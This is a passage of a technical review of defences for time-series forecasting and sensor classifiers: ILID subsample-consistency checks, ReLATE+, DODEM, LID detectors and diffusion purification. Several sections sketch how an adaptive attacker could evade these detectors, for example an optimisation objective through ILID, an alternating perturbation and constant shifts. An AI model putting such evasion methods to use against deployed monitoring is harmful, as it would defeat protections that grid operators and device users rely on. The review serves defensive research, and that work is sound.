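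The operator sets τ using clean windows only. In most tests, Ma and colleagues set τ to the second-lowest similarity score among the clean windows. With 66 windows, only one score is below τ, which they count as a false rejection rate of 1.5%. The expected rate on new clean data is about twice that, 2/67 or 3.0%, because a new clean score is equally likely to take any of the 67 places in the ranking, and two of those are below τ.

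### Detection results

The main attack was directional gradient approximation (DGA), a black-box method that Liu and colleagues developed for these models. It makes a small random change to the input, measures how the forecast moves relative to a target of pure noise, and raises or lowers each reading based on the result.

Ma and colleagues used three hourly datasets. ETTh2 contains the oil temperature of electricity transformers, NI contains power demand in northern Illinois, and Consumption contains national power demand in Romania. Windows had 168 to 720 readings. The attack raised the mean absolute error of the forecasts by 16% to 175%, depending on the model and dataset.

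The results in the table used three subsamples, except those for TimeLLM on NI, which used four. Each test window appeared once clean and once attacked. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Dataset | Test windows | Threshold | Clean windows rejected | Attacked windows accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | ETTh2 | 66 | 0.885 | 3 (4.5%) | 0 |
| TimeGPT | Consumption | 82 | 0.770 | 0 | 3 (3.7%) |
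| TimeGPT | NI | 134 | 0.856 | 7 (5.2%) | 3 (2.2%) |
| TimeLLM | ETTh2 | 69 | 0.852 | 5 (7.2%) | 6 (8.7%) |
| TimeLLM | Consumption | 99 | 0.842 | 1 (1.0%) | 2 (2.0%) |
| TimeLLM | NI | 113 | 0.908 | 4 (3.5%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| TimesFM | ETTh2 | 103 | 0.752 | 3 (2.9%) | 2 (1.9%) |
| TimesFM | Consumption | not stated | 0.804 | 0 | 0 |
| TimesFM | NI | 103 | 0.913 | 4 (3.9%) | 1 (1.0%) |

ILID caught most attacks in every setting, but each measured rate depends on a small number of windows. Six misses in 69 are consistent with an actual false acceptance rate of about 3% to 18%, and one miss in 103 with a rate of up to about 5%.

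Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the windows as independent. ETTh2 has about 17,500 hourly readings over two years, enough for 36 non-overlapping windows of 480 readings. The TimeGPT test used 132 windows, so neighbouring windows must share many readings. Misses also came in clusters, and five of the six missed NI windows listed for TimesFM had numbers between 197 and 202.

Ma and colleagues point out that about 30% of the missed attacks they examined did not make the forecast worse. Others made it much worse, including one on NI that tripled the mean absolute error from 0.406 to 1.245. Excluding harmless attacks might not lower the false acceptance rate, because some of the attacks that ILID caught may have been harmless too.

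White-box attacks on TimesFM, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters, did much more damage than DGA. The attackers used FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, to push NI forecasts towards zero. The forecasts explained 77.4% of the variation without an attack, 59.0% under DGA and 16.1% under PGD. ILID still caught every FGSM and basic iterative example and missed one of 103 PGD examples. However, the attackers did not take ILID into account.

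False alarms would be a burden in a large system. With hourly forecasts for 1,000 meters and a false rejection rate of 3.9%, ILID would flag 936 clean windows a day. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean windows. On ETTh2 with TimesFM and the odd-even split, raising τ from 0.834 to 0.885 cut false acceptances from 8.7% to 2.9% but increased false rejections from 1.9% to 5.8%.

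Ma and colleagues also tried updating the threshold during use by adding each accepted window's score to a buffer and dropping the oldest score. This caught one more attack each on ETTh2 and Consumption and three more on NI, where it also rejected two more clean windows. But if τ remains the second-lowest score in the buffer, it can never fall, because every accepted window scores at least τ, and it rises whenever one of the two lowest scores drops out. Over months of use, ILID would reject more and more clean windows unless the operator reset the threshold.

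### The price of a protected forecast

With three subsamples, each protected forecast takes four calls to the model, one for the full window and one for each subsample. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 TimeGPT calls. That would cover 2,500 protected forecasts, at about 4 cents each instead of 1 cent. An operator who makes hourly forecasts needs about 720 a month for each series, so the plan would cover 13 series without ILID and three with it. The odd-even split needs three calls per forecast, so the plan would cover four series.

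Setting the threshold is cheap by comparison. Running 82 clean windows through three subsamples each takes 246 calls, about $2.40 worth.

If the operator runs the model locally, ILID may need less computation than four full forward passes. The three subsamples together contain only as many readings as the original window, so the total could be closer to twice the computation of a single forecast from that window. The ILID tests don't include running times to confirm this. The subsample forecasts don't depend on one another, so a server with spare capacity could make them in parallel and add little delay.

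### Does random sampling stop an adaptive attacker?

Ma and colleagues argue that ILID resists adaptive attacks because the attacker doesn't know how it samples the window. The operator can choose the subsample length, the sampling pattern and which pairs of forecasts to compare, but these settings then stay fixed. On NI with TimesFM, false acceptance rates were between 1.0% and 6.8% for four subsample lengths.

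An attacker also has only 63 options to guess from, because four subsamples give six pairs of forecasts and the operator can average any non-empty selection of those pairs (2⁶ − 1 = 63). But an attacker who makes all four forecasts agree would pass all 63 checks without knowing which one the operator uses. If the operator instead keeps a random share of the readings, the attacker can average the attack over many random draws.

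The only attack the ILID study calls adaptive changes just 40% of the time steps. ILID missed one of 103 such examples, compared with two for the ordinary attack at the same setting. The attack comes from *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, which aims to alter fewer readings because changing a whole series is often impractical. It was not designed to evade a detector, and it probably makes ILID's task easier. An attacker who changes fewer readings has to change each one more to do similar damage, so the subsamples differ more.

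None of the attacks in the study was optimised through the detector. Such an attack would look for a change δ, within the perturbation budget, that minimises

‖F(X + δ) − t‖² − λ · average of ρ(F(Sᵢ(X + δ)), F(Sⱼ(X + δ))) over all pairs i < j.

Here t is the forecast the attacker wants, Sᵢ picks out subsample i, and λ balances damage against stealth. On TimesFM, the attacker can compute the gradient directly because subsampling and Pearson similarity are both differentiable. Each step needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 forecasts to cover splits into two, three and four subsamples at once. A hundred steps would take 1,000 forecasts and their gradients, which is feasible on a graphics card. Against TimeGPT, the attacker would have to estimate the gradient from paid queries, which would be slower and more expensive.

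Some evasions may not need any optimisation. If the attacker in the toy example adds 2 to every odd-numbered reading and subtracts 2 from every even-numbered one, the window becomes 22, 19, 24, 21, 26, 23, 28, 25. The odd-numbered readings now give the forecast 30, 32, 34 and the even-numbered ones 27, 29, 31, so the similarity is still exactly 1, but the forecast from the full window changes from 28, 29, 30 to 22, 19, 16. Real forecasters are less simple than this one. A split into three subsamples would also break up the pattern, so keeping the split secret does help against this attack.

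ILID doesn't help against a constant shift. If the attacker adds the same amount to every reading, a forecaster that follows the level of its input will shift all its forecasts equally, however the input is split. The ILID tests used a perturbation scale of 0.2 with no stated unit, but the reported errors imply data scaled to a variance of about 1, so this is probably 0.2 standard deviations. If TimesFM's clean errors on NI are roughly normal, a shift of that size would raise the mean absolute error from 0.257 to about 0.3. DGA raised it further, to 0.425, but a constant shift would bias every forecast in the same direction, so an operator might repeatedly buy too much power.

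Ma and colleagues also tried similarity scores based on Euclidean and Manhattan distance. Each missed one attack on NI, while Pearson similarity missed seven. These scores can't detect a constant shift either, because ILID compares the subsample forecasts only with one another. Comparing the forecasts with recent demand could reveal a large shift, though one of 0.2 standard deviations might look like the effect of an ordinary change in the weather.

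### What ILID may be detecting

DGA may be easy for ILID to catch. The attack estimates the gradient by dividing the change in loss, a single number, by the random signal it added to the window. In the formula as Liu and colleagues print it, the perturbation's signs therefore either all match those of the random signal or are all reversed. Either way, the perturbation is a random pattern of ups and downs, which affects the odd and even readings differently.

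The results also suggest that DGA can increase forecast error by little more than random noise does. On ETTh2, TimeGPT's mean absolute error was 0.297 without an attack, 0.301 with random noise of the same strength and 0.312 under DGA. The gap between DGA and noise was wider for some other models and datasets.

ILID might therefore be detecting roughness in general. Adding random noise of the same size to clean windows and counting how many ILID flags would test this, but the study doesn't include this test. If it is detecting roughness in general, an alarm would not be evidence of an attack, because a failing meter can also make a signal rough.

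The NI and Consumption datasets record the combined demand of very many customers, which follows a smooth daily cycle. A single household's demand jumps whenever someone turns on an oven, so forecasts from its odd and even readings would probably agree less, even without an attack.

### A larger follow-up test

Shi and colleagues, including Ma, used the odd-even split in a larger detector. The detector first scores the full window. If the score is suspicious, it smooths the window and scores it again. If necessary, it then scores the odd and even readings separately. A small network combines this evidence with features of the window and its forecasts. Unlike ILID, the detector must be trained on examples of attacks.

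The tests used up to 9,058 windows per attack, half of them clean. With TimesFM, the better of two training methods gave an F1 score of 0.94 on NI under DGA, but only 0.78 on the Romanian data and 0.79 on individual customers' demand. Flagging every window would give an F1 score of 0.67. With TimeLLM, the better method scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the three datasets.

These attacks were large, however. Shi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared change to the window divided by the clean window's squared variation around its average. Distortion under DGA on NI averaged 2.42, whereas changing every reading by 0.2 standard deviations would give about 0.04. A few nearly flat windows could have inflated the average, but the attack probably changed many windows by more than they normally vary.

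Unlike ILID, the system also tries to repair flagged windows so that forecasting can continue. It filters out rapid changes, guided by a similar window from the same user's past. On NI, this reduced the average distortion from 2.42 to 1.58, still higher than the score of 1 that would result from replacing each window with a flat line at its clean average. The repair nevertheless improved the forecasts in every test, and it halved the error that DGA caused in TimeLLM's NI forecasts.

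Detection and repair took 8 ms on average on a workstation with a high-end graphics card, so speed should not be a problem at a control centre. Under the threat model, the attacker knows how the detector works but not its exact parameters. The tests used only DGA and GenIAS, a generator of realistic anomalies, and neither is designed to evade the detector.

### Similar checks fail against backdoors

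Other detectors also check how stable a prediction is, and the tests in *TimeGuard* show that such checks can fail badly in forecasting. The attacks were backdoors (triggers planted in training), not adversarial examples. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked window as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over four attacks and three forecasting models, and the running times are for the traffic data.

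| Detector | What it treats as suspicious | Time | Traffic | Weather | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The forecast barely changes when the window is mixed with clean ones | 111× | 0.506 | 0.462 | 0.474 |
| TeCo | The forecast reacts very differently to different kinds of corruption | 15× | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.574 |
| IBD-PSC | The forecast barely changes when some of the model's internal values are scaled up | 4× | 0.417 | 0.399 | 0.456 |

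The running times depend mostly on the number of extra forecasts. STRIP mixes each window with 100 clean ones, while TeCo makes 16 altered copies by applying four kinds of corruption at four strengths. IBD-PSC also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with TimeGPT. IBD-PSC's AUC was below 0.5 on all three datasets, so it tended to rate clean windows as more suspicious than attacked ones.

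These results don't show that ILID fails, because it flags forecasts that are too unstable, while STRIP and IBD-PSC flag forecasts that are too stable. Those two methods assume that a trigger learned in training should keep working when the input or the model changes. ILID would miss a perturbation optimised to survive subsampling, because the perturbation would be as stable as a trigger.

The number of channels may also matter. The backdoor attacks altered 30% of the channels, and *TimeGuard* attributes the poor detection partly to the unaltered channels diluting the signal. ILID's published results cover one target series per dataset, so similar dilution could occur if an operator averaged its similarity score over many sensors. Scoring each sensor separately would avoid this but cause more false alarms. If each of the traffic dataset's 358 channels had an independent 1% false rejection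 rate, about 97% of clean windows would trigger at least one alarm.

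## ReLATE+: detecting the attack and switching models

ILID flags a suspicious window but leaves the response to the operator. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying the kind of attack and switching to a model that resists it. The researchers tested the system on a desktop PC, using recordings of human movement. It trains three networks every time it chooses a model, although they present it as a way to avoid retraining. That training makes it more useful to a manufacturer choosing a model than to the owner of a sealed device.

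### From incoming data to a chosen model

An engineer first builds a database of results. For each stored dataset, the engineer trains 14 types of neural network, including convolutional networks such as InceptionTime, recurrent networks and hybrids of the two. The engineer attacks each network in seven ways and records its accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of windows whose predicted label the attack changes. A new dataset then goes through four steps.

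1. Two detectors each measure the share of windows that look abnormal, and the system uses the larger share. Below 13%, it treats the dataset as clean. Above 87%, it treats it as fully attacked, and anything in between counts as partly attacked.
2. If there is an attack, a decision-tree classifier (XGBoost) assigns it to one of two groups. The first contains FGSM and three iterated gradient attacks. The second contains DeepFool, ElasticNet and Boundary Attack, which mostly look for the smallest change that alters the label.
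3. The system finds the most similar stored dataset. If the new data are fully attacked, it applies every attack in the chosen group to the stored datasets, makes a comparison for each attack, and takes a majority vote.
4. It takes the three network types that did best on that stored dataset, trains them on the new data, tests them and keeps the best one.

The two detectors in step 1 learn what is normal from clean data. One uses the Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of steady waves, so it suits changes spread over the whole window. The other uses wavelets, which are short bursts at particular times, so it suits brief changes.

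To measure similarity, the system trains a small convolutional network on each dataset and uses its internal features as an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the data. The similarity of two embeddings A and B is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(A, B) = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Each embedding comes from a separately trained network, so this similarity measure partly reflects chance unless something keeps the networks aligned, such as identical starting weights. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, doesn't change its predictions, but it can turn the embedding (1, 0) into (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0 to the original.

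Step 4 reuses only the choice of network type, because a network trained on 24 channels and six gestures can't classify nine channels into 25 words. The owner therefore needs labelled data and enough computing power to train three networks.

### How well the detectors work

The six datasets come from the UEA archive, a multichannel counterpart of the UCR archive. The table gives the percentage of windows flagged by whichever detector flagged more. The last column gives the lowest percentage among the other six attacks.

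| Dataset | Channels | Classes | Clean | DeepFool | Other attacks, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 87.7 | 100 |
| ERing | 4 | 6 | 12.2 | 100 | 100 |
| BasicMotions | 6 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Cricket | 6 | 12 | 6.9 | 54.2 | 100 |
| NATOPS | 24 | 6 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 9 | 25 | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |

The system recognised 40 of the 42 fully attacked datasets as fully attacked. The two failures were the DeepFool attacks on Cricket and NATOPS. On NATOPS, the detector flagged 28 of 180 attacked windows and 22 of 180 clean ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

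On BasicMotions, the Fourier detector flagged every clean window as attacked but flagged no attacked windows under five of the seven attacks. It also flagged nothing on mixtures of clean and attacked data, which suggests a fault in the detector or in the reported figures.

These detection rates apply to a budget of 0.1. When Kocal and colleagues reduced the FGSM budget to 0.01, the wavelet detector flagged an average of 44.0% of windows, down from 92.7%, and the Fourier detector flagged 57.4%, down from 83.3%. Smaller changes should also fool the classifier less often, so missing them matters less, though it is unclear how much less.

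A device that acted on individual windows would raise many false alarms. On the five datasets that the system correctly classified as clean, it still flagged 3.7% to 12.2% of windows. At one window per second, that is about 3,200 to 10,600 false alarms a day.

The attack classifier chose the right group for 88.7% of windows from fully attacked datasets (92.2% for the first group and 84.9% for the second). The results don't show how much choosing the wrong group affects the final model.

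### How close the chosen model comes to Oracle

Kocal and colleagues compare the network type ReLATE+ chooses with "Oracle", the best of the 14 types on each dataset, found by training and testing them all. On clean data, average accuracy was 95.0% for Oracle, 93.45% for ReLATE+ and 81.0% for a single type chosen at random. The attack success rate was higher for ReLATE+ than for Oracle, by 1.9 percentage points on fully attacked data and 2.6 points on partly attacked data. The reported gap of 2.02% is the average of these two differences and the 1.55-point difference in clean accuracy.

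Oracle is only the best of 14 ordinary networks, so a model that comes close to it isn't necessarily robust. On fully attacked UWaveGestureLibrary data, the attack success rate against the chosen model was 42.9%. An adversarially trained network would have been a more informative comparison.

The comparison with random choice also unfairly favours ReLATE+, which tries three network types and keeps the best, while the random baseline tries only one. A single random choice from 14 types has an average rank of 7.5, but the best of three has an average rank of 3.75. Some of the reported advantage must therefore come from trying three types, whether or not the similarity measure works. A fairer baseline would try three random types, or the three with the best average results on the other datasets.

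*ReLATE* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the system, assumed that the attack condition was already known. It was tested on seven datasets and came within 4.2% of Oracle. The smaller gap for ReLATE+ is not evidence that detection helped, since knowing the attack should be at least as useful as guessing it. The datasets and attacks also changed between the two versions.

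### Which computation the system saves

The 77.68% average cut in computation applies to finding and training a model for a new dataset. Oracle trains and attacks all 14 network types, while ReLATE+ does this for only three. If every type took equally long, this would save 11/14 of the computation, or 79%. The similarity measure and the attack classifier add back a few per cent of Oracle's computation.

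ReLATE+ doesn't reduce the computation needed for inference. The chosen network still needs one forward pass per window, and the device must also run the detectors to look for attacks. Fourier and wavelet transforms usually need little computation compared with a neural network. Kocal and colleagues call the overhead of detection negligible, but they are comparing it with training 14 networks.

The savings also exclude the work of building the database. With five stored datasets of similar size, building it takes about as much work as five full searches. If each new dataset then saves 0.78 of a search, the total savings exceed that initial work after seven new datasets.

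Kocal and colleagues did not report memory requirements or time any step on a phone, watch or microcontroller. A device that ran the whole system would have to store the datasets, because step 3 attacks them again. The six datasets contain about 3 million readings, or 12 MB at four bytes each, which would fit easily on a phone but not on many microcontrollers. The device would also need the similarity networks, the attack software and enough memory for training. It would be more practical to run the search on a server and send the device only the chosen network and, if needed, the detectors.

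### An earlier system that switches between two stored models

The same research group had already designed a switch better suited to on-device use. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) combines a detector with two models, one trained normally and one retrained on adversarial examples. It uses the retrained model for suspicious windows and the normally trained one for the rest, which avoids the retrained model's larger errors on clean data. The manufacturer can train both models in advance, so the device runs only the detector and one forward pass per window, but it must store two networks.

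ReLATE+ reports tests on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines, where the task is to predict how long an engine will last before it fails. The detector, trained only on clean data, computes 37 features from a window of sensor readings and applies the local outlier factor, which flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. Its average F2 score, which gives missed attacks more weight than false alarms, was 89%. That figure uses the best of six detector settings for each test, so a single setting fixed in advance would probably do worse.

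On mixtures of clean and attacked data, DODEM's prediction error was up to 64.6% lower than the ordinary model's and up to 52% lower than the retrained model's. On average, it was 21% to 49% lower than the ordinary model's and 15% to 37% lower than the retrained model's, depending on the dataset and attack. Gungor and colleagues tested FGSM and two iterated versions of it, and ran everything on a PC.

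None of the attacks targeted the detector. An attacker could try to evade it, or could make harmless windows look suspicious so that the system uses the less accurate model. The second attack does limited damage, because the retrained model still gives a usable prediction.

### New attacks and attackers who know the detector

ReLATE+ depends on known attacks in most of its steps. Its detectors learn from clean data, so they might catch a new attack, but Kocal and colleagues chose the 13% threshold using attacked data. The classifier has to put every attack into one of its two groups, even one that resembles neither. The model rankings cover only the seven attacks in the database. Kocal and colleagues did not test the system on an attack left out of the database, or on one designed to evade the detectors.

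An attacker can avoid detection by altering few windows. On ArticularyWordRecognition, the detectors flag 3.7% of clean windows. If the attacker alters 9% of the windows and the detectors flag every one of them, the flagged share of the dataset is only about 12.3%, so the system classifies the dataset as clean. The experiments did not reveal this weakness because at least 20% of the windows were altered in each partly attacked dataset. On a device that produces one label per second, 9% is about five windows a minute, enough to trigger a false fall alarm.

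A more capable attacker can target the classifier and detector together. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, do this by adding the detector to the loss:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + s · sign(∇ₓ[L(F(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y) − α · log D(x⁽ᵗ⁾)]).

Here D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is an attack, s is the step size, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. Each step is meant to increase the classifier's error while lowering D(x). On six single-channel UCR datasets and four kinds of network, this method balanced damage and concealment better than the alternatives tested.

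The same approach should work against ReLATE+. Fourier and wavelet transforms are linear, so an attacker can compute gradients through them and penalise changes that raise either score. XGBoost has no useful gradient, but the attacker doesn't need to evade it, because the system doesn't run it on data classified as clean.

Sokerin and colleagues also describe a better way to train a detector. They start with strong attacks, which are easy to detect, and reduce the attack strength by 20% each time the detector exceeds 90% accuracy. This prepares the detector for weaker attacks, but the attacker can still compute gradients through it once it is trained.

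### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Some detectors look for a property that all adversarial examples might share, which would also help against new attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many independent directions the data around a point occupy. They compute it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ between an input x and its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples:

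LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x))]⁻¹.

The formula works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by 4 and a ten-dimensional ball's volume by 1,024. Most neighbours in high dimensions are therefore almost as far away as the farthest one. Neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an LID of 1.7, whereas neighbours at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.5.

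Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher LID because an attack can move an input in directions that real data don't occupy. Their detector calculates LID from the outputs of every layer of the network, using 100 clean examples and 20 or 30 neighbours. A simple classifier, trained on clean, noisy and attacked images, then combines the values. The training set includes noisy images so that the classifier doesn't flag ordinary noise as an attack.

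On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.998 for five attacks. When Ma and colleagues trained it only on a one-step attack similar to FGSM, its AUC for the four other attacks was still between 0.82 and 0.93. They also tried an attack that penalised high LID, but it failed on every image when the detector used all layers.

The attack had no size limit, so its complete failure was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the nearest-neighbour calculation. The gradient moves an input relative to its current neighbours and contains no information about other sets of neighbours that might give a much lower LID.

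Athalye and colleagues got past the detector with an attack that didn't use LID. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples by continuing to alter each input after its predicted label changed, until the model strongly favoured the wrong label. With a budget of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images. High LID may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples.

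Researchers have continued to use LID on signals. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies the same formula to brain recordings, and *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) applies LID to the layers of speech models. *GradID* (2025) measures the dimensionality of gradients instead, so a device would have to run a backward pass.

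LID needs only one forward pass per window, but storing the clean examples takes memory. For a 200-step WISDM window, a convolutional layer with 64 filters could output 12,800 values. Storing these for 100 windows would take about 5 MB for that layer alone. Storing only the final layer's outputs, one value for each of the six activities, would take 2.4 kB. LID distinguished attacks best at the final layer on CIFAR-10, but using only that layer wouldn't fix LID's weakness against high-confidence examples.

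### What detectors cost on industrial sensor data

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, University of Málaga, 2025) measured how well attack detectors work and what computing resources they use. The detectors protected models that identify faults and theft in electric-vehicle charging records, and abnormal conditions in a simulated clean room. The inputs were rows of 6 or 11 values, so most of the detectors examined single time steps instead of windows. The attackers computed their changes on a proxy network and transferred them to the target models.

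The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four attacks and, for MANDA and feature squeezing, also across six target models. "Trained on attacks" means the detector learned from both clean and attacked examples.

| Detector | Charging records | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees), trained on attacks | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Small neural network, trained on attacks | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
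| Isolation forest, trained without attacks | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Generative network, trained without attacks | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| MANDA, which checks predictions against nearby data | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Feature squeezing by reducing precision to 4 bits | 0.09–0.17 | 0.14–0.79 |

CatBoost also detected attacks that were not in its training data. It scored 0.93 on PGD, for example, after training on two other attacks. But all four attacks use gradients from the same kind of proxy, so this is an easy test of generalisation. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks that work without gradients. Many of their attacks were also very large, with budgets of up to 0.91, although the detectors trained only on budgets of up to 0.3. The largest changes are probably easy to detect and may have raised the scores.

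The two detectors trained on attacks took less than 0.1 ms and used about 2.5–3% of the processor, though the neural network's running time occasionally spiked. On a device that needs 10 ms for a forward pass, an extra 0.1 ms would hardly matter. But these measurements come from a simulation with no named edge device, and a watch could be many times slower.

The energy figure is harder to use. Meskini and colleagues report less than 4 × 10⁻⁵ kWh, or 144 joules. Using that much energy in 0.1 ms would require 1.4 megawatts, so if the actual figure is near that limit, it must cover much more than one decision. A 1 watt-hour watch battery could supply 144 joules only 25 times.

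The study also didn't test an attacker who targets the detector. CatBoost's decision trees have no useful gradients, but an attacker who can see which inputs the detector rejects could train a proxy for it, then attack the proxy and the fault-detection model together.

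## Diffusion purification: cleaning the signal before classification

Diffusion purification tries to clean an attacked window so that the existing classifier labels it correctly, whereas a detector can only flag the window. It adds random noise to the input, removes the noise with a second neural network trained on clean data, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, but the second network has to be trained, and the device has to run it, usually several times per decision.

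### How adding noise can remove an attack

A diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual noising process. After t steps of noising, a window x becomes

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number ᾱ_t starts at 1 and falls as t grows, so the signal shrinks while the noise increases. It is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, where β is the variance of the noise added at each step. During training, the network sees x_t and t and learns to predict ε. This takes clean windows but no labels, which helps an owner with little labelled data.

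*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure adds noise only up to an early stopping step, t*, then runs the denoising network from there back to step zero.

Adding noise leaves the attacker's change almost intact. Suppose an attacker changes a reading from 0.50 to 0.55, ᾱ is 0.9933, and the noise draw is 1.2. The clean reading becomes 0.596 and the attacked one 0.646, so the denoiser still has to remove a difference of about 0.05. It was trained only on clean windows with added noise. If its noise estimate includes the attacker's change, it removes that change along with the noise.

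If too little noise is added, the denoiser changes the window only slightly and leaves the attack in place. Too much noise erases details that the denoiser then has to fill in, so a faint hand gesture might turn into stillness. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked inputs become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. However, *NADD* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the cleaned input still belongs to its original class.

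Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 photographs. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy rose until about step 200 of 1,000 and then fell. The best amount of noise also depends on the attack, but a defender has to choose one amount without knowing which attack will come. Nie and colleagues had to run the noising process for twice as long against an attack that bends the image as against one that slightly changes each colour value.

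Unlike randomised smoothing, which also adds noise, purification gives no guarantee.

### Purifying measurements from a power grid

*Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant sensor study. Its data come from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which monitor voltage and current across a transmission grid 30 times a second. Each window covers 12 seconds of four variables from 41 PMUs, or 59,040 readings. A ResNet-50 classifies each window as normal operation or as a voltage, frequency or oscillation event. The dataset has 2,468 labelled windows from the western United States, a fifth of which form the test set.

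Their diffusion model has only 20 steps, and purification adds noise up to step 4. If the noise variances run from 0.0001 to 0.02, as the paper states, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The purifier then returns to step 0 in three runs of the network. Each run estimates the clean window and moves to an earlier step s:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

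Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate. The paper's version omits √ᾱ_s, which makes little difference because its value is above 0.998 at these noise levels. Cheng and colleagues chose the 20 steps, the stopping point and the three runs by searching on validation data.

The table gives the classifier's F1 scores in per cent. BIM is the basic iterative method, and C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. SVD rebuilds the signal from its strongest components.

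| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 8.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 42.4 |
| SVD | 95.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Diffusion purification | 96.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 91.4 |

Purification kept the score above 91% under every attack and lowered it by only 0.6 points on clean data. Its advantage was largest against FGSM, PGD and C&W. Against BIM and DeepFool, the low-pass filter came within about two points of purification and took less than a millisecond.

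All five attacks targeted only the classifier, so the attacker was oblivious to the purifier. At least one attack, DeepFool, also seems to have worked poorly. It normally keeps changing an input until the label changes, with no limit on the size of the change, so it should have pushed the undefended classifier's score far below 51.2%.

Cheng and colleagues support their method with a proof that the l2 distance between a clean window and its attacked version shrinks throughout purification. The noising stage multiplies the distance by √ᾱ, which reduces it by only 0.3% here. For the denoising stage, the proof assumes that the network treats the attack as noise, so that its noise estimate shifts by almost exactly the amount needed to account for the attack. The measured distances fell, mostly early in denoising, but an adaptive attacker would look for a change that breaks this assumption.

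The noise is also far too weak to hide the attack by itself. FGSM moves each reading by 0.05, an l2 distance of about 12 over the window, which is nearly 150 times the noise's standard deviation. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can certify robustness to an l2 distance of at most 3.81 standard deviations. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on how the denoiser responds to the perturbation.

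### Does it run in real time?

A new measurement arrives every 33.3 ms. The table shows the average processing time per measurement. The diffusion purifier ran on a graphics card, and the other methods used several threads.

| PMUs | Low-pass filter | SVD | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | under 1 ms | 12 ms | 18 ms |
| 80 | 1 ms | 27 ms | 24 ms |
| 120 | 2 ms | 45 ms | 29 ms |
| 160 | 3 ms | 76 ms | 34 ms |

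With 40 PMUs, purification leaves about 15 ms for the classifier, but with 160, purification alone takes slightly longer than the interval. An operator could avoid this by purifying once a second, which would be frequent enough for many 12-second windows but would delay some alarms.

The researchers trained their models on a Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation card, and probably used it for the timings too. A control centre could afford such a card, but a battery-powered sensor could not run one. The paper doesn't report the denoising network's size or memory use, so it is hard to estimate how slowly the method would run on a phone.

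A purifier can also cause errors on clean data that differ from its training data. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) explains this for images. Classifiers usually learn from deliberately varied copies of their training images, while diffusion models learn to produce natural ones, so a diffusion purifier pulls an unfamiliar image towards the nearest familiar example. The same could happen to a wearable's data when its owner develops a limp, or to grid measurements after a new power plant opens. The clean F1 score of 96.1% does not rule this out, because the test windows came from the same PMUs as the training windows.

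### Results on network traffic

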